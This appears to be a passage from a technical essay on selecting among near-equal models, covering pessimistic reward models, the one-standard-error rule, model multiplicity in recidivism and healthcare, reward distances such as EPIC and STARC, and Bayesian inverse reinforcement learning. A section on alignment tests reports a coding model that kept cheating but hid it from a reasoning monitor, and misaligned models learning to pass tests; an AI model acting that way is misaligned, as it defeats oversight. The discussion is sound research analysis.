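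Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries written by a language model with one billion parameters. Another language model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. With best-of-64, the win rate rose from 32.0 per cent with the ordinary reward model to 39.2 per cent with the pessimistic one. The table shows the results with PPO, with the KL divergence after training in brackets.

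| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse, which the pessimistic one avoided. But the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did almost as well as the pessimistic one without it, so on this task PET mostly replaced one safeguard with another. Using both reduced the win rate to 36.0 per cent, which suggests the two penalties together were too cautious. PET did better on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the true reward was available. It scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for the best alternative.

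PET's best-of-N policy is also proven to perform comparably to any other best-of-N policy that the preference data cover well. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true reward, and it guarantees little about good behaviour that the data hardly cover.

A similar idea works without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy directly on comparisons. Up to a constant for each prompt, the policy implies a reward proportional to log(π/π_ref), the log of how much more likely an answer has become since training began. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split the comparisons into separate subsets and train one such policy on each. They adjust the policies' implied rewards to a common zero, then take the lowest reward for each answer. The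 final policy gives an answer a probability proportional to the lowest adjusted probability that any of these policies gives it.

Suppose two policies choose among three answers and need no adjustment. One gives the answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The lowest probabilities for each answer are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 after rescaling. The combined policy gives the middle answer the highest probability, although neither original policy did, much as the Chebyshev centre favoured action 3.

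The system can sample from the combined policy without calculating the probability of every possible answer. It draws an answer from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest adjusted probability for that answer divided by the proposing member's own. In the example, it would accept half of the draws. It needs more draws when the members disagree more, so disagreement makes the system slower as well as more cautious.

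Barla and colleagues report consistent improvements over DPO with models of seven and eight billion parameters, and good results at 34 billion. Their proof covers only a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts and answers. Training on separate subsets makes the members' errors more independent, but each member learns from less data. Coste and colleagues instead gave every reward model all the data, because smaller training sets led to higher losses and worse performance.

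### What caution can forbid

Four of the five reward models score y at least two points above w. Choosing by the pointwise worst case still rules out y, because D gives it a 4. If D is wrong about y, a single faulty model has ruled out a behaviour that scores higher than w under the other four.

A larger ensemble makes this more likely, because another member can lower the minimum but never raise it. If the members' errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of fifty reward estimates is on average about twice as far below the true reward as the lowest of five. A developer who trains more models to get a better estimate therefore also gets a more cautious policy.

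The pointwise worst case can also go wrong if the developer hasn't fixed the arbitrary constant in each model's rewards. If D's rewards were all 10 points lower, a shift that means nothing, D would give the lowest reward for every behaviour, so the policy would follow D alone and choose z.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, object that ensembles and KL penalties also lower the value of outputs that the reward model can score accurately. They tested a reward model on outputs that appeared during policy training. It agreed with a stronger reward model on 75.9 per cent of comparisons when a response contained only tokens that were plausible continuations under its training data, but on only 58.1 per cent when the response contained at least one token that was not.

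Their alternative assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and leaves the others unchanged, so a policy that uses only supported tokens gets the same values as it would without a penalty. This addresses the complaint about familiar outputs, but it heavily penalizes unfamiliar ones, including good answers of a kind missing from the data. With the pessimistic reward model of Xu and colleagues, a policy produced good summaries at a KL divergence of 114, so a policy can move far from its starting point without getting worse.

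Supporters of caution can reply by making it adjustable. The uncertainty-weighted rule still chooses y for any λ up to about 0.71, and Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked well. They could compare those values because they had a stand-in for the true reward. A developer without one has to choose λ by judgement or collect new human comparisons.

Using regret instead of reward also selects y, and it removes the problem of arbitrary constants, because only differences within a model count. But minimax regret does not reliably guard against over-optimization. If A gave x a reward of 23 instead of 9, choosing y would risk a regret of 16, while choosing x would risk only 5. The rule would then pick x, even though A may have greatly overrated it. The pointwise worst-case value of x would still be 2.

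The remaining reply is to limit which members count as plausible. Without D, the lowest rewards are 5 for w, 3 for x, 7 for y and 4 for z, so choosing by the pointwise worst case gives y. PET sets such a limit through its loss term. But in the running example, D's loss is only 0.004 above A's, less than half a standard error, so the loss gives no good reason to exclude D.

A developer could instead use the second-lowest reward for each behaviour, so that no single model can rule out a behaviour. This is a simple example of the quantile-based rules that Hahami and colleagues suggest for rewards with occasional extreme values. The second-lowest rewards are 5 for w, 3 for x, 7 for y and 5 for z, so the policy again chooses y. Ignoring D's low reward for y is a mistake if D is the only model that has detected a real defect in y. But D may instead be faulty, and the table doesn't show which is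 true.

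## The case for a further test, or for keeping more than one model

The developer could try to find out whether y has the defect that D's low reward suggests. Choosing the best score, a central candidate or the most cautious option uses only the numbers already in the table. A developer can instead choose among near-equal models based on a property that the objective left out, or keep several models and use their disagreements as information.

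The developer can choose a model for another property with little increase in the measured loss. Replacing A with E raises the loss by 0.005, half of one standard error. The developer might then get a model that is easier to inspect, treats groups of people more evenly, or does better on a test that played no part in training.

### Choosing the simplest model

The one-standard-error rule is a well-known way to do this. The developer estimates each model's error by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the rest. The developer then picks the simplest model whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. According to *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022), Breiman and colleagues applied the rule to regression trees in 1984 and reported that it made the trees less unstable. For the five reward models the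 limit is 0.410, so all five qualify.

The limit of one standard error is a convention with no particular basis in theory. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) compares it to the 5 per cent significance level, another convention, which would correspond to a limit of about 1.6 standard errors. The rule can also shrink models severely. *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019) examined the lasso, a regression method that drops variables with little predictive value. The rule chose models half the size of those with the lowest error, and in one simulation it was equivalent to using about 23 per cent of the training data.

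The original rule also does not account for the models sharing the same data. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) estimated the number of resonances, or energies at which an atomic nucleus reacts especially strongly, from a set of measurements. The original rule gave far too low a number. A modified rule that allows for the correlation between models gave an excellent estimate, although the researchers had picked its threshold with that result in mind. Correlation would also matter for the five reward models. If their errors had a correlation of 0.98, the standard error of a difference would be 0.002, and only B would be within one standard error of A.

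Another variant, used in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024), adds one standard error to each candidate's estimated loss and picks the lowest total, so nobody has to decide which model is simplest. A candidate with a loss of 0.404 and a standard error of 0.003 would beat one with a loss of 0.400 and a standard error of 0.010. This gives some protection against the optimizer's curse, because a candidate with a noisy score must have a bigger lead to be chosen.

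### Why a simple model is often available

These rules are useful only if the near-equal set contains a simple model. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that a large set usually does. They assume that every complex model has a simple model within some distance δ, then count how many balls of radius δ fit inside the near-equal set without overlapping. Each ball contains at least one simple model, so the set contains at least as many simple models as balls.

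Suppose a model is a single number, and a simple model is a number with one decimal place. Every number is within 0.05 of a simple model, so any interval of width 0.1 contains one. If all the numbers from 2.13 to 2.63 have nearly equal loss, five such intervals fit in that range, and it contains five simple models, from 2.2 to 2.6. If only the numbers from 2.13 to 2.17 have nearly equal loss, no such interval fits, and the range contains no simple model.

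Rudin and colleagues illustrate the argument by predicting loan defaults from the credit records of FICO, an American credit-scoring company. Seven kinds of model, including an eight-layer neural network, had average test accuracies between 69.7 and 73.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. A decision tree with only seven leaves, which an algorithm found in 8.1 seconds, reached about 72 per cent. The more complex models also relied on different information. Scrambling one variable, a measure of how much of their available credit people were using, raised the loss of a logistic regression by 23 per cent but had no effect on another equally accurate model.

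*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why this happens so often with records of this kind. When outcomes are noisy, complex models overfit, so the analyst moves to a simpler family, where a larger share of the models performs about as well as the best. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms as a rough check. If they perform similarly, the set of near-equal models is probably large.

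A simple model can also help people supply information that the objective lacks. Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, where complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Because the power engineers could understand the logistic regression, their comments helped her team correct the data and refine the problem, which made the predictions more accurate. But she doesn't extend the argument to images and language, where very large networks dominate, so someone choosing among reward models for a language model can't assume that a simple one is available.

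### Choosing for fairness or robustness

For some kinds of simple model, an algorithm can list the whole near-equal set. Rudin and colleagues describe one called TreeFARMS, which finds every small decision tree with a low enough score. A user can then search the list for a fair model, or for one whose predicted risk never falls as the number of past offences rises, instead of training again for each new requirement.

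The packing argument doesn't guarantee that the search will succeed. It works for simple models because every complex model has a simple one near it, and fair models may not be spread so evenly. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) claims only that a large set can reasonably be expected to contain models with properties like fairness. The optimizer's curse also applies to the new criterion, so the model that scores as the fairest of 1,000 on a small sample will tend to look fairer than it is.

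*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) defines multiplicity in a way that covers all these criteria. Two models show multiplicity if they perform similarly on every metric in one list but differ on some other metric. The other metric can be performance on unfamiliar data, as it was for the 50 image classifiers tested on pixelated photographs. A developer who expects pixelated images can add them to the list of metrics, which leaves fewer near-equal models. Developers can do the same for any property that someone has thought of and can measure.

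### A test kept out of training

The property that matters most may be hard to measure. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend, and any test for alignment will sometimes give the wrong result. Some alignment researchers argue that such a test is far more useful for selecting among finished models than for training them.

Suppose a developer has many ideas for training a model, and 10 per cent of the resulting models are aligned. Aligned models pass a test 90 per cent of the time, and misaligned ones fail it 90 per cent of the time. Of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, another 90 pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, up from 10 per cent.

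The developer could instead add a penalty for failing the test to the training loss. If a small change to a misaligned model's parameters is enough to make it pass, training will probably find that change. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10 per cent. OpenAI researchers saw a similar result when they penalised a coding model whenever a monitor found evidence of cheating in its written reasoning. The model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in that reasoning.

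The general formula for selection is Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

In the example, the odds of alignment rise from 1:9 to 9:9. With a worse starting point and a weaker test, selection helps very little. If only 1 per cent of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds rise from 1:99 to 2:99, a chance of about 2 per cent. Further tests help if their errors differ from those of the first. In the first example, passing a second test of the same quality with independent errors would raise the chance of alignment from 50 to 90 per cent. If the same misaligned models passed both tests, the chance would stay at 50 per cent.

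The argument also assumes that each candidate's alignment is independent of the others', which is doubtful for models that differ only in their random seed. In the extreme case, there is a 10 per cent chance that every model from a recipe is aligned and a 90 per cent chance that none is. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes will eventually get a pass either way, so the final model still has only a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. The developer has to count the earlier failures as evidence against the recipe.

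### When training on the test is better

Other researchers reply that both factors in the formula depend on how the developer trains the models. Training on a test usually makes the test less informative, but may also raise the share of aligned models.

Suppose training on the test raises the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 per cent but makes aligned and misaligned models equally likely to pass. The developer then has a 60 per cent chance of getting an aligned model, compared with 50 per cent from selection alone. If training raises the share only to 30 per cent and leaves aligned models twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the chance after selection is 46 per cent, which is worse than selection alone.

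The better outcome is more plausible if a model's values form early and then persist. A weak model may be unable to fool a test that a stronger one could fool easily, so training on the test early could push the model towards good behaviour while the test still works. Nobody knows whether values persist this way, so the numbers above show only what the answer depends on.

Cost is another reason to train on the test. In the first example, only 18 per cent of models pass, so the developer needs between five and six training runs on average to get one that passes. If the budget covers only three runs, there is a 55 per cent chance that none of the models will pass. A developer who can afford only one run, and will have to use the result, should care mostly about how likely training is to produce an aligned model.

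A test can also lower the chance of choosing an aligned model. Suppose it counts the mistakes a model admits to, and fewer is better. An honest model with minor faults may fail, while a dishonest one passes by admitting nothing.

A developer can train on some tests and hold others back. The held-back tests are useful only if a model can't pass them in the same way it learned to pass the others, which is difficult to check. A developer can also use a good test on small trial runs to find out which training ideas work, and then use the best one for the main training run. This makes better use of the results than picking another idea at random after each failure.

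### How repeated selection wears a test out

A test used to select models stays valid only if the developer discards each model that fails and draws the next candidate without using the result. In practice, developers look at what failed and change how they train the next model, so the test becomes a slow form of training.

Suppose several rounds of changes raise the pass rate from 18 to 60 per cent. If the test still works as well as before, 62.5 per cent of the models are now aligned, and a passing model has a 94 per cent chance of being aligned. But the changes may have taught misaligned models to pass. If the share of aligned models is still 10 per cent and misaligned ones now pass 57 per cent of the time, a passing model has only a 15 per cent chance of being aligned. The pass rate is the same in both cases, so the developer needs a different test to find out which one has occurred.

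Even random error accumulates faster when the developer designs each new candidate after seeing whether the earlier ones passed or failed. The guarantee for the best-scoring candidate, with its margin of 3.9 percentage points for 50 candidates and 10,000 test cases, assumed that the developer had fixed the list in advance. When the candidates depend on earlier results, the guarantee must cover every candidate that any sequence of results could have led to. For 50 candidates, that is up to 2⁵⁰ − 1 possibilities, and the margin grows to 8.8 points. It grows further if the developer sees exact scores. A developer can keep tests reliable for longer by having someone else run them and report only a pass or a fail, and by saving at least one test for the final decision.

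### Keeping several models

A further test still ends with one model. Some researchers object to using a single model for decisions about people, because near-equal models can treat the same person differently. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how often this happens in Catalonia's prisons, which have used a risk-assessment system called RisCanvi since 2009.

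Singh and Castillo assembled records of about 17,500 prison releases. They used about 10,100 to train simple scoring models that predict whether a person will return to prison for a new crime within five years, and kept the releases from 2019 for testing. They looked for models whose balanced error (the average of the error rates for people who reoffend and people who don't) was within one percentage point of their best model's, and kept those with the smallest differences in error rates between groups. This produced 78 models with quite different weights. Two models picked at random made the same prediction for 91 per cent of people. All 78 agreed on nearly 70 per cent, and most of the others had scores close to the threshold.

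Agreement of 91 per cent means that the models mostly make the same mistakes. If the models in a large set are each wrong 30 per cent of the time, and their errors are spread as evenly as possible over people, two of them agree only 1 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 58 per cent of the time.

One way to handle the disputed cases is to average the models' outputs. This gives everyone one consistent answer, but the system has to run every model, and the result is harder to explain than a single score sheet. Singh and Castillo prefer to give each person the lowest risk that any of the 78 models assigns, based on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Each score still comes from one model that a person can read, although different people may get their scores from different models.

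The table compares this rule with RisCanvi and with single scoring models that Singh and Castillo trained without selecting for fairness. The figures cover people released in 2019, 29 per cent of whom reoffended.

| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Non-reoffenders labelled as reoffenders | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Single model (average of ten) | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
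| Lowest risk of 78 models | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

The lowest-risk rule had the highest balanced accuracy of the methods compared for handling disagreement, which included averaging and random choice. But it beat a single model by only 0.6 points, and it mostly trades one kind of error for another. Far fewer people are wrongly labeled high-risk, but the system misses almost twice as many who go on to reoffend. Raising the threshold on one model would make a similar trade.

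Singh and Castillo suggest that the rule did well because most people don't reoffend and the training data contained too few people who hadn't, since researchers must wait five years to be sure. Both reasons are specific to this kind of problem. Like the pointwise worst case, the rule takes a minimum over the models, so adding models can lower the result but never raise it.

The system could also abstain and pass disputed cases to a person. Jain and colleagues describe a proposal to do this when an ensemble's predictions are too inconsistent. In Catalonia, abstaining whenever any of the 78 models dissented would leave about 30 per cent of cases undecided. In the study of medical images, where each group had 50 models, it would leave between 1.2 and 50 per cent undecided. The system would refer fewer cases if it abstained only when, for example, fewer than nine in ten models agreed.

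Abstention is worthwhile if the person who takes over has information that the models lack. Otherwise, that person is only guessing in place of the models. Abstention also doesn't prevent errors when the models agree on a wrong answer.

### Drawing a model at random

Another proposal is to draw a model from the near-equal set at random. The benefit is clearest when many institutions make similar decisions. Suppose three out of ten near-equal models would reject a qualified job applicant. If ten employers all use the same one of those three models, all ten reject the applicant. If each employer draws a model independently, the chance of ten rejections is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million.

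This doesn't help someone whom every model rejects, and Jain and colleagues found many such people. They simulated a hospital choosing which of 1,000 patients to enrol in a care programme with too few places. In one version, the programme had 250 places, and about 320 patients qualified because they would have at least two chronic illnesses the following year. They used four methods to produce models with nearly equal losses and, for each model, gave the places to the patients it ranked highest.

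The study compared the models' selections with every possible selection that included the same number of qualified patients. Even with only five places and ten applicants, six of them qualified, there are 60 ways to choose four qualified people and one unqualified person. Two random selections from the full range treated a patient the same way about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent for selections by two near-equal models. Between 10 and 30 per cent of qualified patients did not get a place under any of the models. In a programme with 250 places, at least 70 qualified patients must miss out, but they need not be the same people each time.

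Averaging the models didn't solve this problem. The averaged model selected noticeably older patients than a random draw from all the equally good selections would have. Choosing the least discriminatory model had limits too. Among the patients it selected, Black patients had at least 1.1 times as many chronic illnesses as White patients, which suggests that they had to be sicker to get a place. Some equally good selections had a ratio below 1.

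The full range of selections is an unrealistic standard, though, because a hospital would have to know in advance which patients would turn out to qualify. Jain and colleagues also tested a lottery near the cutoff, which a hospital could run. A programme with 200 places would give 150 to the patients with the highest predictions and allocate the other 50 by weighted lottery among the next 100. The researchers estimated that this would lower the share of places going to qualified patients by around 1 per cent, with a range from almost nothing to about 2 points in the four main settings.

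The benefit also varied with the number of places. When half of the patients could have a place, two lottery selections treated a patient the same way 89 per cent of the time, compared with 94 to 99 per cent for the near-equal models. When only a quarter could, the lottery's figure was 94 per cent, and some of the methods for producing models gave figures almost as low or lower. The lottery needs only one model, so an institution that wants to spread its errors may not need a near-equal set.

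Singh and Castillo point out that people affected by a decision often dislike leaving it to chance. For a developer training one policy, drawing at random also lowers the expected reward and has no comparable benefit. If the developer draws one of the five reward models and follows it, the policy chooses y with probability 0.6, x with probability 0.2 and z with probability 0.2. Its expected reward, averaged over the five models, is 6.2, compared with 7.0 for always choosing y.

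Institutions can also deliberately keep different models. Heilmann and colleagues study federated learning, in which organisations such as hospitals train models together without sharing their data. The model that is best on average may serve a hospital with unusual patients badly, so Heilmann and colleagues define a separate set of near-equal models for each participant. Each participant can then pick a model that suits its own data, provided it has enough data to choose reliably.

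### Asking where the models disagree

Heilmann and colleagues also use disagreement between models to find where the developer should collect more data. If near-equal models often disagree about some group of people, the existing data may not be enough to settle those cases.

Jain and colleagues describe a method called reconciliation that uses disagreement in a similar way. Suppose one model predicts a 30 per cent risk for a group of people, another predicts 60 per cent, and 50 per cent of the group have the outcome. The first model is further off, and raising its predictions for this group by 20 points reduces its mean squared error there by 0.04. Repeating this wherever the models differ substantially makes them more accurate and brings them closer together.

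With reward models, the developer can ask people to compare the behaviours on which the models disagree. Of the five models, only D scores z above y. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers y to z is 95 per cent if A is right, 88 per cent for B, 73 per cent for C, 5 per cent for D and 98 per cent for E. If the five models start out equally probable and one person prefers y, D's probability falls from 20 per cent to 1.3 per cent. If the person prefers z, it rises to 68 per cent. If the person is instead asked to compare x and y, and prefers y, A's probability falls from 20 per cent to 3 per cent.

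By contrast, telling A from E by their losses could take about 32 times as much ordinary test data, most of which would concern behaviours like w.

These calculations assume that one of the five models is right and that people's answers follow the formula. Real answers are noisier, so the developer would want more than one answer. The policy must also be able to produce y and z safely, in a form that people can judge, which may not be possible if the behaviour is dangerous or its effects take years to appear. The new comparisons aren't a fair sample of ordinary use, so the developer should adjust their weights before including them in the overall loss. If all five models overrate the same behaviour by the same amount, comparing them won't show the developer that it needs testing.

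## Whether the middle of the set is itself a good model

Choosing a central candidate makes sense only if closeness to the other candidates is meaningful and the space between them contains good models. People who favor choosing the best-scoring candidate doubt both conditions.

### A change that moves the medoid

C is the medoid of the five reward models, with a total distance of 18. Suppose the developer adds 10 to each of C's rewards, giving 15, 14, 17 and 16. This changes neither C's loss nor the behaviour of a policy trained on it. But C's total distance rises to 160, and B becomes the medoid with 58. The switch is arbitrary, though it does no harm here because B also leads to y.

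Changes of scale cause a similar problem. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. Conversely, for any non-constant reward function R, 0.001 × R and −0.001 × R are very close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

In tasks with several steps, a third change is also harmless. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s. It then replaces the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ with

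R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later. Suppose there is no discounting, and a corridor has a potential of 4 while everywhere else has 0. A robot then gains 4 points on entering the corridor and loses 4 on leaving it, so a route through the corridor has the same total as before. With discounting, the additions along an endless route cancel out except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

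Adding a constant is a special case. If γ is 0.9, a potential of −100 in every state adds 10 to the reward at every step. This is harmless if the task never ends. But if a robot could end the task early, the extra 10 points per step would give it a reason to keep going.

### Distances that ignore these changes

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores all three changes. Its first stage removes shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

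R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the states S and S′ and the action A are independent random draws. Raising the potential of s lowers the first term but raises the average of −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so the two cancel. The other terms do the same for s′ and for constant shifts. The second stage calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and turns it into a distance,

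√((1 − ρ) / 2),

which is 0 for rewards that rise and fall in exact proportion and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation ignores scale, so the result does too.

For the five reward models, which score single behaviours, the first stage only subtracts a constant from each model's rewards. The table gives each model's total distance to the other four, with equal weight on w, x, y and z.

| Model | Sum of absolute differences | The same, with 10 added to C | EPIC distance, with or without the 10 |
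|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 | 67 | 3.37 |
| B | 20 | 58 | 1.64 |
| C | 18 | 160 | 1.65 |
| D | 34 | 72 | 2.71 |
| E | 23 | 59 | 1.87 |

With EPIC, the constant no longer matters, but the medoid is B by a very small margin. C had looked closer to the other models than it was because its rewards vary the least. The choice between B and C therefore depends on whether the developer thinks the size of the differences in reward is meaningful.

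Ignoring scale also gives every model equal weight in an average. In the earlier case where A gave x a reward of 23, x had the higher mean reward. If the developer first centres each model's rewards on zero and scales them to the same spread, y averages 0.38 and x averages −0.33, so y has the higher mean. As with the medoid, ignoring scale helps only if the 23 is an error.

EPIC also requires the developer to choose how to weight the transitions, and Gleave and colleagues call this weighting the coverage distribution. If the developer leaves out x because no policy will use it, the distance between A and E falls from 0.70 to 0.17, and D replaces A as the model furthest from the rest. So the middle of the set depends on what the developer expects policies to do.

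In return, a small EPIC distance limits the harm from using the wrong reward. Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for reward R_B falls short of the best policy under R_A by at most

16K ‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R_A‖₂ measures the typical size of R_A's rewards, and K measures how badly the coverage distribution underrates the transitions that the two policies actually make. K is at least 1. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, no policy can fall short by more than 20. With a distance of 0.1, the guarantee can be as weak as 16 even if K is 1, so it is useful only for very close rewards.

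*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises a practical problem with the first stage. Because EPIC draws states independently, a learned reward function has to score transitions unlike any in its training data, and its scores can be inaccurate. Differences between near-equal models on these inputs are the weakest evidence of which model is right.

STARC (standardised reward comparison) takes the environment into account. It adjusts the rewards, divides them by their overall size and then measures the distance between them. One version of the adjustment replaces each reward with the action's advantage under some fixed policy, which is how much better it is to take that action once and then follow the policy than to follow the policy throughout. This removes shaping and averages over an action's possible outcomes. The earlier rewards R and R′, where R gave 1 to each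 of two equally likely outcomes and R′ gave 2 to one and 0 to the other, therefore have a STARC distance of zero.

That is correct for a policy that stays in the same environment but wrong for a developer who will use the reward in a different one. Skalse and colleagues prove that the STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower limit on the worst possible regret in the given environment, and show that EPIC gives neither on their definition of regret. Gleave and colleagues explain that no distance could give a lower limit for every environment, because in an environment where actions have no effect, all policies do equally well, however different the rewards.

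All these measures are pseudometrics. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that a pseudometric can assign a distance of zero to rewards that are not identical. Choosing a medoid with one of these measures therefore means choosing a kind of behaviour, and any reward of that kind will do.

### Two ways round an obstacle

Even with a good distance measure, the middle of the set can be a bad model. Suppose eight policies steer a robot past a pillar that extends half a metre to either side of the centre line. Four pass on the left, at 1.3, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.8 metres from the centre line, and four pass on the right at the same distances. All eight avoid the pillar, but their average path runs along the centre line, so a robot that follows it hits the pillar.

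A medoid is always one of the candidates, so here it avoids the pillar. But it tends to be the candidate closest to the gap, because that one is nearest to the candidates on the other side. A developer could instead sort the policies into clusters and take the medoid of the largest cluster. The table compares the three rules, with positions on the left written as negative numbers. The last two rows add a ninth policy to the original eight.

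| Policies | Mean | Medoid | Medoid of the largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four on each side | 0 (hits) | −0.8 or 0.8 (clears by 0.3 m) | 1.0 or 1.1 on either side (clears by at least 0.5 m) |
| Ninth policy at −0.6 | −0.07 (hits) | −0.6 (clears by 0.1 m) | −1.0 (clears by 0.5 m) |
| Ninth policy at 0.1 | 0.01 (hits) | 0.1 (hits) | 1.0 or 1.1 on either side (clears by at least 0.5 m) |

The case in the last row could occur if the developer's tests did not include the pillar. The ninth policy would then score as well as the others, and the medoid rule would pick it even though it is the only policy that crashes.

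The medoid of the largest cluster is the safest of the three here, but the developer has to decide what counts as a cluster. Adding a single policy can also move the choice from one cluster to another. That doesn't matter if the two clusters are equally good, but if they aren't, having five policies in one and four in the other is poor evidence about which is better. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models by EPIC distance and argue that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct, since several methods arrived at a similar result. This argument is more convincing when the methods differ than when one recipe produced most of the cluster.

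In the running example, B, C and E form a cluster, with EPIC distances of 0.25 or less between them. A and D are 0.99 apart, close to the maximum. B is the medoid of both the cluster and the whole set, so the extra step does not change which model is selected.

The average fails at the pillar because it minimises the squared distance to the candidates, which greatly understates how bad a collision is. Averaging the rewards that the policies maximise, rather than the policies themselves, avoids this. Suppose each of the eight policies maximises a reward that falls by one point per metre from its preferred position and by a further 10 points if it hits the pillar. The mean reward is −11.05 at the centre and −1.05 at 0.8 metres on either side, so a policy that maximises it goes round the pillar.

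A policy that chooses between "left" and "right" also avoids the worst of the problem, because averaging the probabilities gives half to each and none to driving straight ahead. The robot still has to keep to one choice, since choosing again at every step could make it switch back and forth in front of the pillar. The danger is greatest when a developer averages continuous outputs such as steering angles.

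### The mean reward or the most probable one

Averaging rewards has critics of its own. In inverse reinforcement learning, a developer infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed inferring a posterior over reward functions. They assume that an expert who has reward R chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to

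exp(αQ*(s, a, R)),

where Q* is the total reward the expert can expect by taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and α is the developer's confidence in the expert. The expert usually chooses good actions but sometimes makes mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer.

Ramachandran and Amir recommend the mean of this posterior. It has the smallest expected squared error as an estimate of the reward, and by the argument for averaging rewards, the best policy for it has the smallest expected shortfall. They claim the shortfall result for several ways of combining shortfalls from different starting states, but their proof supports only adding them up. They reject the MAP reward because the posterior usually has several peaks, and the highest may not be typical.

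In their simulations, on tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, the mean reward was closer to the true reward than an earlier algorithm's result was, and it led to better policies. They also prove that the earlier algorithm gives the MAP reward under a particular prior when the expert is optimal and the demonstrations cover every state. The simulations therefore come close to comparing a mean with a MAP estimate, but the priors were different and the experts were not optimal.

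Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for the MAP reward over the mean because the mean averages over infinitely many rewards under which the expert's behaviour would be wrong. Each of these rewards may be improbable, but together they can shift the mean so far that its best policy contradicts the demonstrations.

They illustrate this with five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the first state. The true reward is 0.1 in the first state, 1 in the last and 0 in between, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy always tries to move right, and the demonstrations show this action in every state. The developer has to infer the rewards of the two end states, knowing that both lie between 0 and 1. The best policy for the MAP reward matches the demonstrations,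 but the best policy for the mean reward chooses the other action in the first state. With a uniform prior, it also chooses that action in the second state.

If a robot that tries to move past either end stays where it is, we can calculate that moving right is best everywhere only when the last state is worth at least 3.9 times as much as the first. Only about 13 per cent of possible reward pairs meet this condition, so the mean starts far from the rewards that give the right policy. Choi and Kim say they centred their first prior on the true reward, but restricting it to values between 0 and 1 moves its means to about 0.47 and 0.54. Its peak stays on the true reward, which favours the MAP estimate. The prior isn't the whole explanation, though, because the MAP reward also gave the right policy with the uniform prior.

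### A test of the objection

An invented example with one decision shows what each side is optimising. An expert chooses between actions a and b, and the developer considers five equally probable rewards. Under the first, a is better by 1 point. Under the other four, which differ only in how they value other situations, b is better by 1 point. With α = 1, the expert chooses the better action 73 per cent of the time.

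The expert chooses *a* once. The first reward now has a posterior probability of 40 per cent, and the others have 15 per cent each. The first is therefore the MAP reward, and its policy chooses *a*, as the expert did. The mean reward is 0.19 points higher for *b*, so its policy chooses *b* and contradicts the only demonstration.

If the developer believes the assumptions, the mean is the right choice. There is a 60 per cent chance that b is better and the expert made a mistake, so the expected loss is 0.60 for choosing a and 0.40 for choosing b. The MAP reward is the most likely of the five to be exactly right, but that isn't what matters when choosing between a and b. If the expert chooses a twice, the probability of the first reward rises to 65 per cent and both methods select a.

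If the developer knows that the expert never makes mistakes, the four rewards that favour b are impossible, so the posterior should give them no weight, and the mean then favours a. More generally, if the expert's policy is optimal under every reward in a set, no other policy earns more under any of them, so none can earn more on average. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe the feasible set as a polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains every average of its members.

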